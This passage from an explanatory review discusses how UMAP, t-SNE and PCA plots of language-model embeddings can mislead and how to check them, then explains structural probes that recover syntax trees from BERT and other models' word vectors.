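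The UMAP plot showed structure that a PCA plot missed, even though the first two principal components held about 98% of the variance. It had a fin along one side, made of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces. Tokens farther out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them, which suggested that the model had learned to count spaces. In a plot of the first three components, the fin disappeared into a dense cluster. A streak of numerals in the UMAP plot appeared only in the fifth component. The third to sixth components held similar, tiny shares of the variance, so Wang and colleagues saw no good reason to plot the third and leave out the others.

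This is a strong argument for looking beyond the leading components, but a weaker one for using UMAP in particular, because plotting the later components in pairs might also have revealed the fin. UMAP's advantage was that it revealed the fin without anyone having to know which components to plot.

The fin is convincing because Wang and colleagues checked it in several ways. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every plot. They also grouped tokens by how many spaces preceded them and compared the groups' averages on the original 16 numbers. Finally, they repeated the analysis on three more models, trained from different random starting points, and found a fin in each. The fin developed less consistently, with a group of spacing tokens breaking away from the main body during training in only two of the four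 models.

### When t-SNE and UMAP agree

In the arithmetic study from the previous section, t-SNE and UMAP both split each digit's cluster into strands, one for each carry. Because the two methods are closely related, Wen and colleagues overstate the case when they call this agreement "strong evidence" that the structure is intrinsic to the model. Both methods reduce the data to links between near neighbours, then lay out the dots by attraction and repulsion. De Bodt and colleagues place them on a single spectrum, along which methods differ mainly in the strength of the attraction. Coda and colleagues note that changing t-SNE's exaggeration setting produces layouts like UMAP's.

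Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP plots rules out some errors, such as a bug in one program or an unlucky starting layout. It is much weaker evidence against errors that both methods tend to make. For example, both can turn a continuous spread into islands, so similar islands in both plots are closer to one piece of evidence than to two independent pieces.

Wen and colleagues also ran a better check in the original 2,560-dimensional space. They took sums in which the digits in one column added up to the same result before the carry, so a carry of 0, 1 or 2 gave three different answer digits. For each sum they calculated a "carry potential", the exact amount contributed by the columns to the right. A potential of 1.51 means a carry of 1. They then measured each vector's distance from the centre of the middle group (carry 1). The distance fell as the potential approached that group's range and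 rose again beyond it, forming a V. The V appeared for most column results, with exceptions where the answer digit wraps round from 9 to 0.

That measurement used no plotting method, so it supports the ordering of the strands far better than a second plot could. The V would look the same even if the two outer groups were right next to each other, so a full check would also measure the distance between them.

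### Whether to use these plots at all

The sharpest criticism comes from single-cell biology, where researchers represent each cell by the activity of thousands of genes and UMAP plots are almost everywhere. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) emphasises how the plots distort the data. Wang and colleagues cite it for two of UMAP's failings, that it loses global structure and that it makes data look evenly dense when they are not. De Bodt and colleagues report that critics have compared the plots to art and to reading tea leaves, and have called for researchers to abandon them.

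The best argument for abandoning t-SNE and UMAP plots is that readers find it hard to ignore a gap, even after reading in the caption that gaps are meaningless. If every pattern needs a separate test in the original space anyway, a published plot may add little except a false impression that readers keep after the test contradicts it.

Jeon and colleagues (2025) draw attention to how often researchers misuse such plots. User studies that de Bodt and colleagues cite suggest that people tend to ignore what the methods optimise and prefer eye-catching plots, which favours those with well-separated groups. People will therefore tend to choose a method that exaggerates separation because its plots are eye-catching, whether or not they are accurate. A common defence is that the methods are fine when used carefully, but these studies suggest that careful use may be rarer than one would hope.

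Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue that the plots are useful in practice. De Bodt and colleagues make this case most fully, but they are not neutral, since Kobak also co-wrote their review, along with McInnes, who created UMAP. They compare the plots to microscopes. A plot can reveal something nobody thought to test for, and they give examples from their own work, including clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts. Plots also help people find duplicates and wrong labels, and let readers inspect data that few would download. De Bodt and colleagues add that clustering algorithms get less criticism, although they also depend on subjective choices and arguably distort more by forcing every point into a group.

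The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Bodt and colleagues themselves say that a two-dimensional plot should not support definitive scientific statements. The two sides still differ on whether the discoveries are worth the false impressions. They probably are for a researcher exploring a model's embeddings, who loses only the time it takes to test a false lead. The critics have the better case when a figure is published without such a test.

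### Checking a t-SNE or UMAP picture

The easiest check is to redraw the plot with several random seeds and a wide range of perplexities or numbers of neighbours. Some runs should start from random layouts. If every run starts from the same PCA plot, the islands may keep their relative positions simply because they started there.

The next is to report how many neighbours the plot keeps, compared with chance. If Q is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that the plot keeps, a random layout of n points has an expected Q of k/(n − 1). De Bodt and colleagues rescale the score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

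$$R=\frac{(n-1)Q-k}{n-1-k}$$

With 301 sentences, a random layout keeps about 17% of each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours on average. A plot that keeps 40% scores (120 − 50)/(300 − 50) = 0.28 after correcting for chance. Trustworthiness is a poor substitute for this score, as the example of the square showed.

The plot of the real vectors should look clearly different from a plot of structureless data made by the same program with the same settings. The structureless data can come from shuffling each coordinate separately, as described for PCA. A tougher test uses random vectors drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the real ones. That distribution has no clusters, so any islands in its plot come from the method.

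In the Wikipedia plots, de Bodt and colleagues coloured the dots by running a clustering algorithm on the UMAP layout itself, so the colours were bound to match UMAP's islands. They warn against using the colours for anything except annotation. Comparing the islands with labels from outside the plot, such as dictionary senses, is a real test. Checking whether the pattern appears in a second body of text is another. All the sentences in the "die" plot came from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, so a pattern that disappears in novels or news reports may be a feature of the encyclopedia rather than of the word.

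The most important test doesn't use the plot. For word senses, it can be the nearest-centroid test on held-out sentences. Another option is the precision measure that van der Hoorn and colleagues proposed in 2025, which is the share of a point's total neighbour weight, as calculated in the first phase, that goes to points with the same label. If an occurrence of "die" has 90% of its weight on occurrences with the same meaning, the grouping exists before any dots are placed. Small neighbourhoods tend to score higher on precision, so van der Hoorn and colleagues also measure recall, the share of all the other points with its label that a point is linked to. Recall depends heavily on the size of the group, though. If a point is linked to 15 of the 300 others with its label, its recall is only 5%, even if all the points with that label form a single cluster.

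## Recovering a syntax tree from word vectors

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP show the strongest differences or similarities among vectors, and for the words of a single sentence these may not be grammatical. The structural probe, introduced by Hewitt and Manning in 2019, is a matrix trained specifically to find grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested it on BERT and two newer models, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The probe recovered grammatical links far more accurately than distances between the raw vectors did, though it favoured words close together in the sentence.

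### Fitting the probe

The known trees come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* whose grammatical structure linguists have annotated. A set of rules converts the annotations into dependency trees. By convention, parsing researchers use some sections of the collection for training, one for tuning and one for testing.

The treebank has one entry per word, but BERT splits some words into pieces. Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of a word's pieces to get one vector per word. They trained a separate probe for each layer, and in the larger BERT, layers 15 and 16 gave the best results. Picking the best of 24 layers on the test sentences would slightly inflate the score, so it is better to choose the layer using the tuning sentences.

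Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the vectors of two words in a sentence. The probe is a matrix B that turns each vector into a new one, and its prediction for the tree distance between the words is

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

which is the squared length of the difference between the new vectors. If B turns some direction into zero, differences along that direction stop counting. This lets the probe ignore what a vector contains about meaning or spelling. Training adjusts the entries of B to minimise

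$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Bigr|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence s and $d_T(i,j)$ is the true tree distance. The inner sum adds up the errors for all pairs of words. Dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating, since a sentence of 40 words has about 16 times as many pairs as one of ten. BERT itself doesn't change during training.

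All pairs count equally in this sum. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, and only 19 of them are links in the tree, so training mostly fits the longer distances. Hewitt and Manning chose this strict test because they wanted to know whether the vectors reflect the tree distance between every pair of words, not just which word each one depends on. They expected that a neural network trained as a probe would find more of the links, but that they would learn less from it about how the vectors are arranged.

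### From distances to a tree

If the predicted distances were exact, the tree would link every pair of words at distance 1. The predictions are approximate, so Hewitt and Manning computed a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect the two words.

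Every set of points, even a random one, has a minimum spanning tree, so getting a tree from the procedure is not evidence of grammar. The tree has to match the sentence's true syntax tree, and the match is usually measured by the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true links that the recovered tree contains.

In "The dog chased a cat", the main verb, "chased", is the root of the tree. "Dog" and "cat" depend on it, "The" depends on "dog", and "a" depends on "cat". A rule that links each word to the next would get three of the four links right and miss the one between "chased" and "cat", for a UUAS of 75%. A tree chosen at random over n words contains on average 2/n of the true links, or 10% for a 20-word sentence.

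A spanning tree doesn't show which word in a linked pair depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of $Bh_i$ approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In the example, "chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "cat" have depth 1, and "The" and "a" have depth 2. The deeper word in each linked pair is the dependent. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) notes, the structural probe is therefore two probes, and most later work, including the tree pictures, uses only the distance probe.

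### The original results

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo against several baselines that contain useful information but shouldn't be able to parse. ELMo is slightly older than BERT and reads each sentence in both directions with recurrent layers, which process words one after another.

| Source of the tree or vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root identified | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
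| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of those vectors | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| ELMo with an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
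| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The correlations are Spearman rank correlations. For distance, the calculation compares, for each word, the true and predicted order of the other words from nearest to farthest. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The published figures average over sentence lengths from 5 to 50 words, with each length counting equally. UUAS depends on the short distances and the correlation depends on all of them, so layer 15 can score higher on UUAS while layer 16 scores higher on the correlation.

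ELMo's context-free vectors do badly on links because they don't even contain a word's position. They still identify the root more than half the time, probably because the root is usually a verb and many words are recognisable as verbs on their own. The weighted average halves a word's weight with each step away from the word being represented, which adds some information about position. This raises the UUAS to about the score obtained by linking each word to the next.

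The untrained layer is the most informative baseline. It has the same size and design as ELMo's first trained layer, but its weights are random, so it mixes information from neighbouring words without having learned how. It reaches 59.8%, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees departed from a left-to-right chain mostly in simple ways. The trained layer reaches 77.0%, so training accounts for about 17 points. BERT has no matching baseline, so its 22-point lead over the untrained ELMo layer combines the effects of training and a different design.

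A UUAS of 81.7% means that the recovered tree of a typical 20-word sentence has three or four wrong links out of 19. Some are mistakes no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, an error Hewitt points out in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. The same post shows four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all of them, and largely did so even when the verb had the wrong form. But Diego-Simón and colleagues later tested thousands of sentences and found that intervening nouns and ungrammatical verbs do cause the probe to make errors.

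B doesn't need to be large. Its number of rows, k, is the number of dimensions left after the transformation, and Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in UUAS once k passed 64 or 128. The limit was about the same for ELMo and both sizes of BERT. The larger BERT has 1,024 numbers per vector, so a small part of the space is enough to recover the tree. Coenen and colleagues compared the syntax matrix with one they trained to separate word senses, and found signs that the two use nearly perpendicular parts of the space. That would explain how a single word vector can reflect both the word's place in the sentence and its meaning.

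### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones, but they left open why. Squaring doesn't change which pairs of points are closer, so it doesn't affect the spanning tree of a given set of points. But it does change the distances that B is trained to produce, and Coenen and colleagues showed that plain distances can't match most trees exactly.

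Suppose a head R has three dependents, C₁, C₂ and C₃, and the straight-line distances between the words' vectors equal their distances in the tree. Then R is at distance 1 from both C₁ and C₂, which are 2 apart. The path from C₁ to C₂ through R is therefore as short as the straight line between them, so R must be their midpoint. By the same argument, R is also the midpoint between C₁ and C₃. But only one point lies directly opposite C₁ at the same distance from R, so C₂ and C₃ must be the same point, which contradicts their distance of 2.

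The argument holds in any number of dimensions, so adding more doesn't help. It applies to any word with at least three links, such as "dog" in "The big dog barked", which is linked to "The", "big" and "barked". The only exceptions are chains, which are trees in which no word has more than two links.

With squared distances, the same head is easy to place. Put R at zero and each dependent one unit along its own axis. Each dependent is then at squared distance 1 from R, and by Pythagoras' theorem, any two dependents are at squared distance 1 + 1 = 2 from each other. Coenen and colleagues extend this to every tree. The root goes at zero, and every other word goes at its head's position plus a new step of length 1, perpendicular to all the steps used so far:

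$$f(\text{root})=0,\qquad f(\text{word})=f(\text{head})+e_{\text{word}}$$

If the path between two words in the tree has m links, it consists of m perpendicular steps of length 1, so the squared distance between the words is exactly m. Any other exact solution for the same tree has the same shape, perhaps rotated or mirrored.

A tree of n words has n − 1 steps, and each step needs its own dimension. The 64 dimensions that are enough for the probe could therefore hold the exact tree of a sentence of up to 65 words, which covers nearly all newspaper sentences. A plane can hold the exact tree of a sentence of at most three words. Any two-dimensional picture of a larger tree distorts some distances, even if the model's vectors encode the tree exactly.

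We can also ask about powers between plain and squared. Suppose that distance raised to the power p has to equal tree distance, and that a head has k dependents. Each dependent is at distance 1 from the head, and any two of them must be $2^{1/p}$ apart. However, k points at distance 1 from a common centre can't all be far from one another. Their squared distances, averaged over all pairs, are at most 2k/(k − 1), because over all pairs these add up to k² minus the squared length of the sum of the k vectors. An exact solution therefore requires

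$$2^{2/p}\le\frac{2k}{k-1}$$

This allows at most two dependents for p = 1, which agrees with the proof above, and at most four for p = 1.5. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches 2, so no power below 2 works for every tree. For any power above 2, every tree has an exact embedding, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of its shape.

Squaring thus works mainly because of the geometry of trees. A probe trained on plain distances would struggle with any model, however well that model represented syntax, because the arrangement it was trained to find can't exist.

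### Random branches

The steps don't have to be exactly perpendicular. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as in the random walks discussed earlier. Coenen and colleagues therefore consider a "random branch" version, in which each word's position is its head's position plus a random step. Each of the step's d coordinates is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the step's length is about 1.

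Consider two words with m links between them. The difference between their vectors is a sum of m independent random steps, some with a minus sign, which doesn't affect their distribution. Each coordinate of the difference is then normal with variance m/d, and the squared distance is

$$D=\frac{m}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}z_k^2$$

where the $z_k$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of such a variable has mean 1 and variance 2. D therefore has mean m and variance $(m/d)^2\cdot 2d=2m^2/d$, which gives a standard deviation of

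$$m\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

The paper prints √(m/2k) instead, which appears to be a slip because it doesn't follow from the paper's own definition. With the corrected formula, the relative error is the same for every pair of words, about 4% with 1,024 dimensions and 18% with 64, whereas the printed formula would make long distances relatively more accurate than short ones.

Building a tree this way requires very little coordination, since each word needs only its head's position and a random step of its own. An illustrated note from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) describes how the positions could emerge gradually. Every word starts at a random point and has a fixed random vector. It then moves repeatedly towards its head's current position plus that vector, until the words approximately form a tree. The argument shows that such a mechanism would be simple, but not that BERT has one,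 even though the repeated moves could be compared to the layers of a network.

### A perfect tree on a plane

"The dog chased a cat" has five words, so representing its syntax tree exactly takes four dimensions. The table lists the ideal vectors and their positions after PCA. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, the axis can be flipped to put the root at the top.

| Word | Ideal vector | Position on the plot |
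|---|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.54) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.60, 0.17) |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.60, 0.17) |
| The | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.97, −0.44) |
| a | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0.97, −0.44) |

The plot looks like a textbook tree, with the verb at the top, the nouns below it on either side and the articles at the bottom. It keeps 84% of the variance, but the loss is uneven. The squared distance between "The" and "a", the two words farthest apart, falls only from 4 to 3.79, while each of the four true links shrinks from 1 to 0.5. PCA here preserves long distances better than the short ones that define the tree. The spanning tree is still correct in this case because the links are still the shortest distances. The closest unlinked pair, "dog" and "cat", is at a squared distance of 1.45.

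The shape alone is little evidence about grammar. No word in this sentence has more than two links, so the tree is a chain running from "The" through "dog", "chased" and "cat" to "a". Its ideal vectors form a walk of four equal, perpendicular steps, and PCA turns any such walk into an arch. If the vectors reflected only word order, with an equal perpendicular step from each word to the next, the dots would form the same arch with "a" and "cat" swapped.

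A head with many dependents is much harder to draw. If the head is at zero and six dependents each lie one unit away along a different axis, the variance is 1/7 in each of five perpendicular directions and 1/49 in the sixth. Two components keep 39% of the total, and because five directions tie for the largest variance, the choice of two is arbitrary. One valid choice puts the six dependents in a regular hexagon around the head. Another puts four of them in a cross, with the other two directly on top of the head. In real vectors, small irregularities would break the tie and determine how the picture looks.

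Neither plot is enough to recover the tree. In the hexagon, neighbouring dependents are as close to each other as they are to the head, but in the full space the squared distance between them is twice their squared distance to the head. The spanning tree should always come from the probe's full-dimensional output.

### The published pictures

Coenen and colleagues made their tree pictures with PCA, described in the first section. They also tried t-SNE and UMAP but found the results harder to interpret. This makes sense because a tree's shape depends on longer distances, which those methods largely discard. Solid lines join linked words, and their colour shows how far the distance between the words is from its ideal value. Dotted lines join unlinked words that, before the projection, were much closer than expected.

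"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" compares a projection of BERT's vectors for the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels" with three other projections of the same tree. One uses the ideal vectors, one uses random branches, and one places every word independently at random. BERT's projection resembles the first two but not the third. The comparison is useful because it shows what a perfect result would look like after the same projection, and few published projections include that.

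The sentence is a poor test of grammar, though. Under the treebank's usual conversion rules, and leaving out the full stop, its links form a single chain: The, field, has, reserves, of, barrels, million, 21. The ideal picture is therefore again the arch of a walk with perpendicular steps. Linking each word to the next would get six of the seven links right, or 86%, compared with 48.9% on the whole test set. Vectors that reflected only word order could therefore produce a very similar picture, except that "21" and "barrels" would swap places. The same picture made from ELMo's untrained layer would be a harder control to beat than fully random positions, which are an easy one.

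The solid lines come from the treebank, so they form the correct tree wherever the dots are, even in the random control, where the layout is poor. The line between "barrels" and "of", for example, shows only how the sentence was annotated. The positions of the dots are the only evidence about BERT in the picture. A viewer can judge them by how long the lines are, how often they cross, and whether unlinked words stay apart.

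Someone making such a picture could draw the recovered spanning tree instead, as Hewitt and Manning did in their figures. They drew the true tree above each sentence and the recovered links below it, so readers could see the mistakes. A plot of dots could show true links as solid lines and wrongly recovered ones in red. With a UUAS of 81.7%, a 20-word sentence would typically have three or four red lines, which would make the plot less impressive but more informative.

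The colours and dotted lines show that prepositions tend to be too close to words they relate to, as with "part" and "of" or "sale" and "of", while pairs of nouns are often too far apart. Coenen and colleagues averaged the squared length of each type of link over many sentences. In an ideal tree, every average would be 1. The actual averages ranged from about 1.2 for particles (such as "up" in "gave up") and adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for fixed expressions (such as "as well as") and passive auxiliaries (such as "was" in "was sold").

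A long link can still be recovered, because a link stays in the spanning tree unless a chain of shorter hops connects the same two words. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored each type of link separately on the smaller BERT and found that fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the easiest to recover, while adverbial clauses were the hardest. The models differ, but the contrast makes sense, because an auxiliary can be far from its verb and even farther from everything else, whereas a short link between two clauses may have many words nearby that could form a chain of shorter hops.

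The averages are all above 1, probably in part because B keeps some information unrelated to the tree. If each word's vector contains an independent random part, every squared distance grows by roughly the same amount. This lengthens short links the most proportionally but mostly preserves the ranking of pairs by distance. Such noise wouldn't explain why some types of link are twice as long as others. Google PAIR suggests that the differences could reflect something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence, or that BERT's tree could have links of unequal length.

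A tree can be exact even if its links differ in length. If each link of weight w is a step of length √w in a new perpendicular direction, the squared distance between any two words equals the sum of the weights on the path between them. In such a tree, the squared distance from "The" to "chased" should equal the squared distance from "The" to "dog" plus that from "dog" to "chased", however long the two links are. If the squared distances don't add up along paths, the varying lengths are errors in the tree and not weights.

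## Checking a recovered tree

A recovered tree that matches 80% of a linguist's links is good evidence that the vectors contain something related to grammar. But the match could also arise because the probe learned from its training trees how individual words usually link, or because the vectors mostly record which words are close together in the sentence. The score also depends on the formula for distance and on the linguists' conventions for drawing trees.

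### Did the probe learn the grammar itself?

The structural probe has to fit too many sentences to memorize each tree, but it could still memorize how individual words usually attach. For instance, "the" nearly always attaches to a noun shortly after it, and a probe could learn this from the annotations even if the model did nothing to connect the two words.

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity score, described in the first section, is hard to apply to trees. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) didn't use it in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* because it assigns random labels to individual words, while a tree describes a whole sentence.

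One check would be to give every word in the vocabulary a random point in space, the same in every sentence, and treat the minimum spanning tree of a sentence's points as its "true" tree. These trees have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can recover them in new sentences only by memorising the words' points. If a probe finds 75% of the real links and 15% of the random ones, memorisation probably explains little of its score on real trees. If it finds 60% of the random links, that score is much weaker evidence that the embeddings encode syntax.

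*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* describes a different comparison, which keeps the matrix B and changes only what training rewards. The structural probe's training penalises errors in the distances between all pairs of words. The rival, a simple parser, minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2-\min_{T'}\sum_{(i,j)\in T'}\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

where T is the true tree and T′ ranges over all possible trees for the sentence. The first sum is the total length of the true tree and the second is that of the shortest tree. The difference is zero if the true tree is the shortest.

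"The dog chased a cat" shows that this requires much less of the vectors. If a parser puts every linked pair of words at distance 1 and every other pair at distance 2, the true tree has a total length of 4, any other tree is longer, and the parser's loss is zero. The structural probe's training would penalise these distances, because "The" and "a" are four links apart in the tree but the parser puts them at distance 2. For the word "The", the rank correlation between true and predicted distances is only 0.77, because the parser places three of the other words equally far away.

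The experiment used the last layer of multilingual BERT and treebanks for nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When the researchers replaced the predicted distances with path lengths in the recovered trees, the correlations were almost equal, with the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006.

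The two methods have the same number of adjustable parameters, so the parser's advantage doesn't come from a larger capacity to memorise. The structural probe's UUAS is therefore not an upper limit on how much grammar the vectors contain. A reviewer objected that building trees into the training makes it impossible to tell whether the trees were already there. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* replies that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. That reply is fair if the claim is that the links are recoverable, but weaker if the claim is Hewitt and Manning's, that distances across the whole sentence follow the tree, because the parser doesn't test this. The paper tentatively prefers UUAS as the better-understood measure, but someone drawing a whole tree has good reason to report both measures.

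Nonsense words can show whether a probe relies on meaning. "The wug daxed a blick" has the same tree as "The dog chased a cat", and a reader can work it out from the articles, the word order and the ending "-ed". With the real words, a reader could also guess from meaning that the dog does the chasing. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested syntactic probes on such "Jabberwocky" sentences, and Diego-Simón and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the probes don't generalise to this kind of sentence.

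A lower score on nonsense is hard to interpret, though, because BERT splits an invented word into unfamiliar pieces, and the word's vectors may then be poor for reasons unrelated to grammar. A useful intermediate test would use real words in senseless combinations, such as "The theory drank a carpet". A probe that succeeds on these sentences but fails on those with invented words like "wug" probably has a problem with unfamiliar words, while one that fails on both depends on meaning.

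### Is it word order or word meaning?

The rule that links each word to the next scores 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, so about half the true links join neighbours. This makes it possible to calculate how well a probe must be doing on the harder half. If b is the share of links that join neighbours and U is the probe's UUAS, then even a probe that found every neighbouring link must have found at least

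$$\frac{U-b}{1-b}$$

of the longer ones. For layer 16 of the larger BERT, this is (81.7 − 48.9)/51.1, or 64%. For ELMo's untrained layer it is 21%. BERT's score therefore can't be mostly a matter of joining neighbours, although the comparison between 82% and 49% makes the probe look better at long links than it needs to be.

Diego-Simón and colleagues investigated why probes have trouble with longer links. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2, Mistral-7B and the larger BERT, using 11,827 sentences from an English web treebank, and measured how the probes' recovery of true links varied with the number of words a link spans, its depth in the tree and how predictable its words were. Accuracy fell with distance and depth, but predictability made little difference. At a depth of ten links from the root, the probes did no better than distances between the raw vectors.

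In ordinary text, long links tend to occur in complicated sentences, so the researchers generated 80,000 sentences that vary link length and sentence complexity separately. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from its verb without adding another noun. At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject-verb link had already dropped by about 40 percentage points.

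The researchers tested depth with clauses inside clauses, such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". In the innermost clause, "fox" and "protects" are always neighbours, yet accuracy on this link fell as nesting increased. The raw vectors did as well as the probes on this link, presumably because neighbouring words already have similar vectors. Within a single sentence, however, the deeper links were easier than the outer ones because their words are closer together, so distance seems to matter more than depth.

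A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors in the probes' trees. In a sentence like "some neighbours by some boys rest", the subject of "rest" is "neighbours", but the probe trained on Llama-2 tended to link the verb to both "neighbours" and "boys". Since a tree of n words has only n − 1 links, the extra link displaced a correct one, typically the link between the preposition and its noun. The probe trained on BERT made this error less often, perhaps because BERT processes the sentence in both directions.

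But the errors also depended on grammatical number. The probe made more errors when both nouns agreed with the verb in number than when only the true subject did. Number wouldn't have mattered if the probe had relied on distance alone, so the vectors evidently contain some grammatical information that affects its output, even if it often favours the nearer noun. The researchers suggest that training contributes to this bias, because most links in the treebank are between neighbouring words, and point out that the model itself may represent some long links poorly.

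The findings on predictability and nonsense words seem to conflict. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from the predictability finding that a probe should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long links. But an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, which an invented word lacks. A probe could therefore depend heavily on word meanings and still work well on surprising words.

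To study the influence of particular words more directly, Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on five models and scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. They found that a linear probe doesn't necessarily recover better trees from the vectors of larger or newer models. The smaller BERT had the highest overall UUAS, at 81.5%. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 78.3%, and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, scored lowest at 76.2%.

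Across relations, two measurements of distance and one of word variety accounted for 74% of the variance in the smaller BERT's scores. The fitted rule was

$$\text{score}\approx 1.045-0.252\,m+0.163\,s-0.082\,H$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance between the linked words. With natural logarithms, doubling every distance lowers the expected score by 0.252 × 0.69, or about 17 percentage points.

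H measures the variety of the words that others depend on in that relation. It is similar to ordinary entropy but treats similar words as partly the same:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

where p(x) is how often word x is the head in the relation, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with nothing in common, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.5, it falls to 0.42. Each extra bit lowers the expected score by about 8 points.

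An abstract representation of "object of a verb" should work equally well for all verbs, so Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of variety as a limit on abstraction in the models. The probe may cause the effect instead, because it uses one matrix for every head, and a varied set of heads is harder to fit. The evidence for the effect is also a regression over 42 relations, which differ in many other ways. Distance doesn't fully explain the probe's performance either. Clauses that serve as a verb's object, as in "I think he needs cookies", occur at a very wide range of distances from the verb, but the probe recovered the distant ones about as often as the near ones.

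The same study tested whether scrambled text would be enough by probing a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained only on sentences with their words in random order. The best UUAS was 9.3%, roughly what a random tree would get. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that their findings can't come from knowledge of which words occur in the same sentences. But the score is suspiciously low. ELMo's context-free vectors reached 26.8% on the same treebank without any information about word order, so the probe must also do poorly on the scrambled model's vectors for some other reason, and the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of word order.

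### Is the geometry right?

The structural probe assumes that tree distance is a squared distance after a linear map. White and colleagues argued that there is no reason to expect a model to store grammar in a form suited to linear maps. They kept B but passed the result through a curve known as a radial-basis function (RBF):

$$2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This distance grows at first and then levels off, never exceeding 2. The new probe has as many adjustable numbers as the old one. On multilingual BERT, the new probe improved UUAS in all six languages tested. The gain was 4.8 points in English (from 58.0% to 62.8%) and ranged from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. The distance correlation fell in English, Finnish and Korean. Two other curves gave no consistent improvement.

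The RBF probe's gain in UUAS doesn't support White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. The RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance $\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$ rises, so both distances rank the pairs of words in the same order, and a spanning tree depends only on that order. Using the RBF probe's learned B in the linear formula would therefore recover the same trees, with the same UUAS.

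The curve must therefore have helped by leading training to a better B. Since the RBF distance can't exceed 2, training can't separate pairs five links apart from pairs ten links apart, and it mostly separates linked words from the rest. This is close to what the parser does, and it improves UUAS for the same reason. White and colleagues suggest that the focus on short distances may explain why UUAS improved more than the correlation did.

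They prefer an explanation based on how BERT passes information between words. The strength with which one word draws on another also involves an exponential. This strength is proportional to the exponential in their formula under certain conditions, including that the transformed vectors all have the same length. BERT also transforms the two words with different matrices, whereas the probe uses one for both. The resemblance is a reason to try the curve, but the improvement doesn't confirm the explanation.

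Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe (2021) splits the linear map into a rotation V and a separate stretching factor for each axis, collected in a diagonal matrix D:

$$\lVert DV(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

A rotation followed by a stretch along each axis can represent the same distances as an unrestricted B. Every matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation, possibly with a reflection, and the second rotation doesn't change any lengths. The restricted form is easier to interpret because stretching factors near zero identify directions that don't matter for the tree. Researchers can also use one rotation for several properties to see whether they depend on the same axes.

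None of these distances distinguishes "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in both sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore trained a "polar probe" to represent the type of a link by its direction. Write $s=h_i-h_j$ for the difference between two linked words' vectors. Training adds a second penalty to the structural probe's, with ten times the weight:

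$$\operatorname{average}\Bigl(\cos(Bs,Bs')-\mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\Bigr)^2$$

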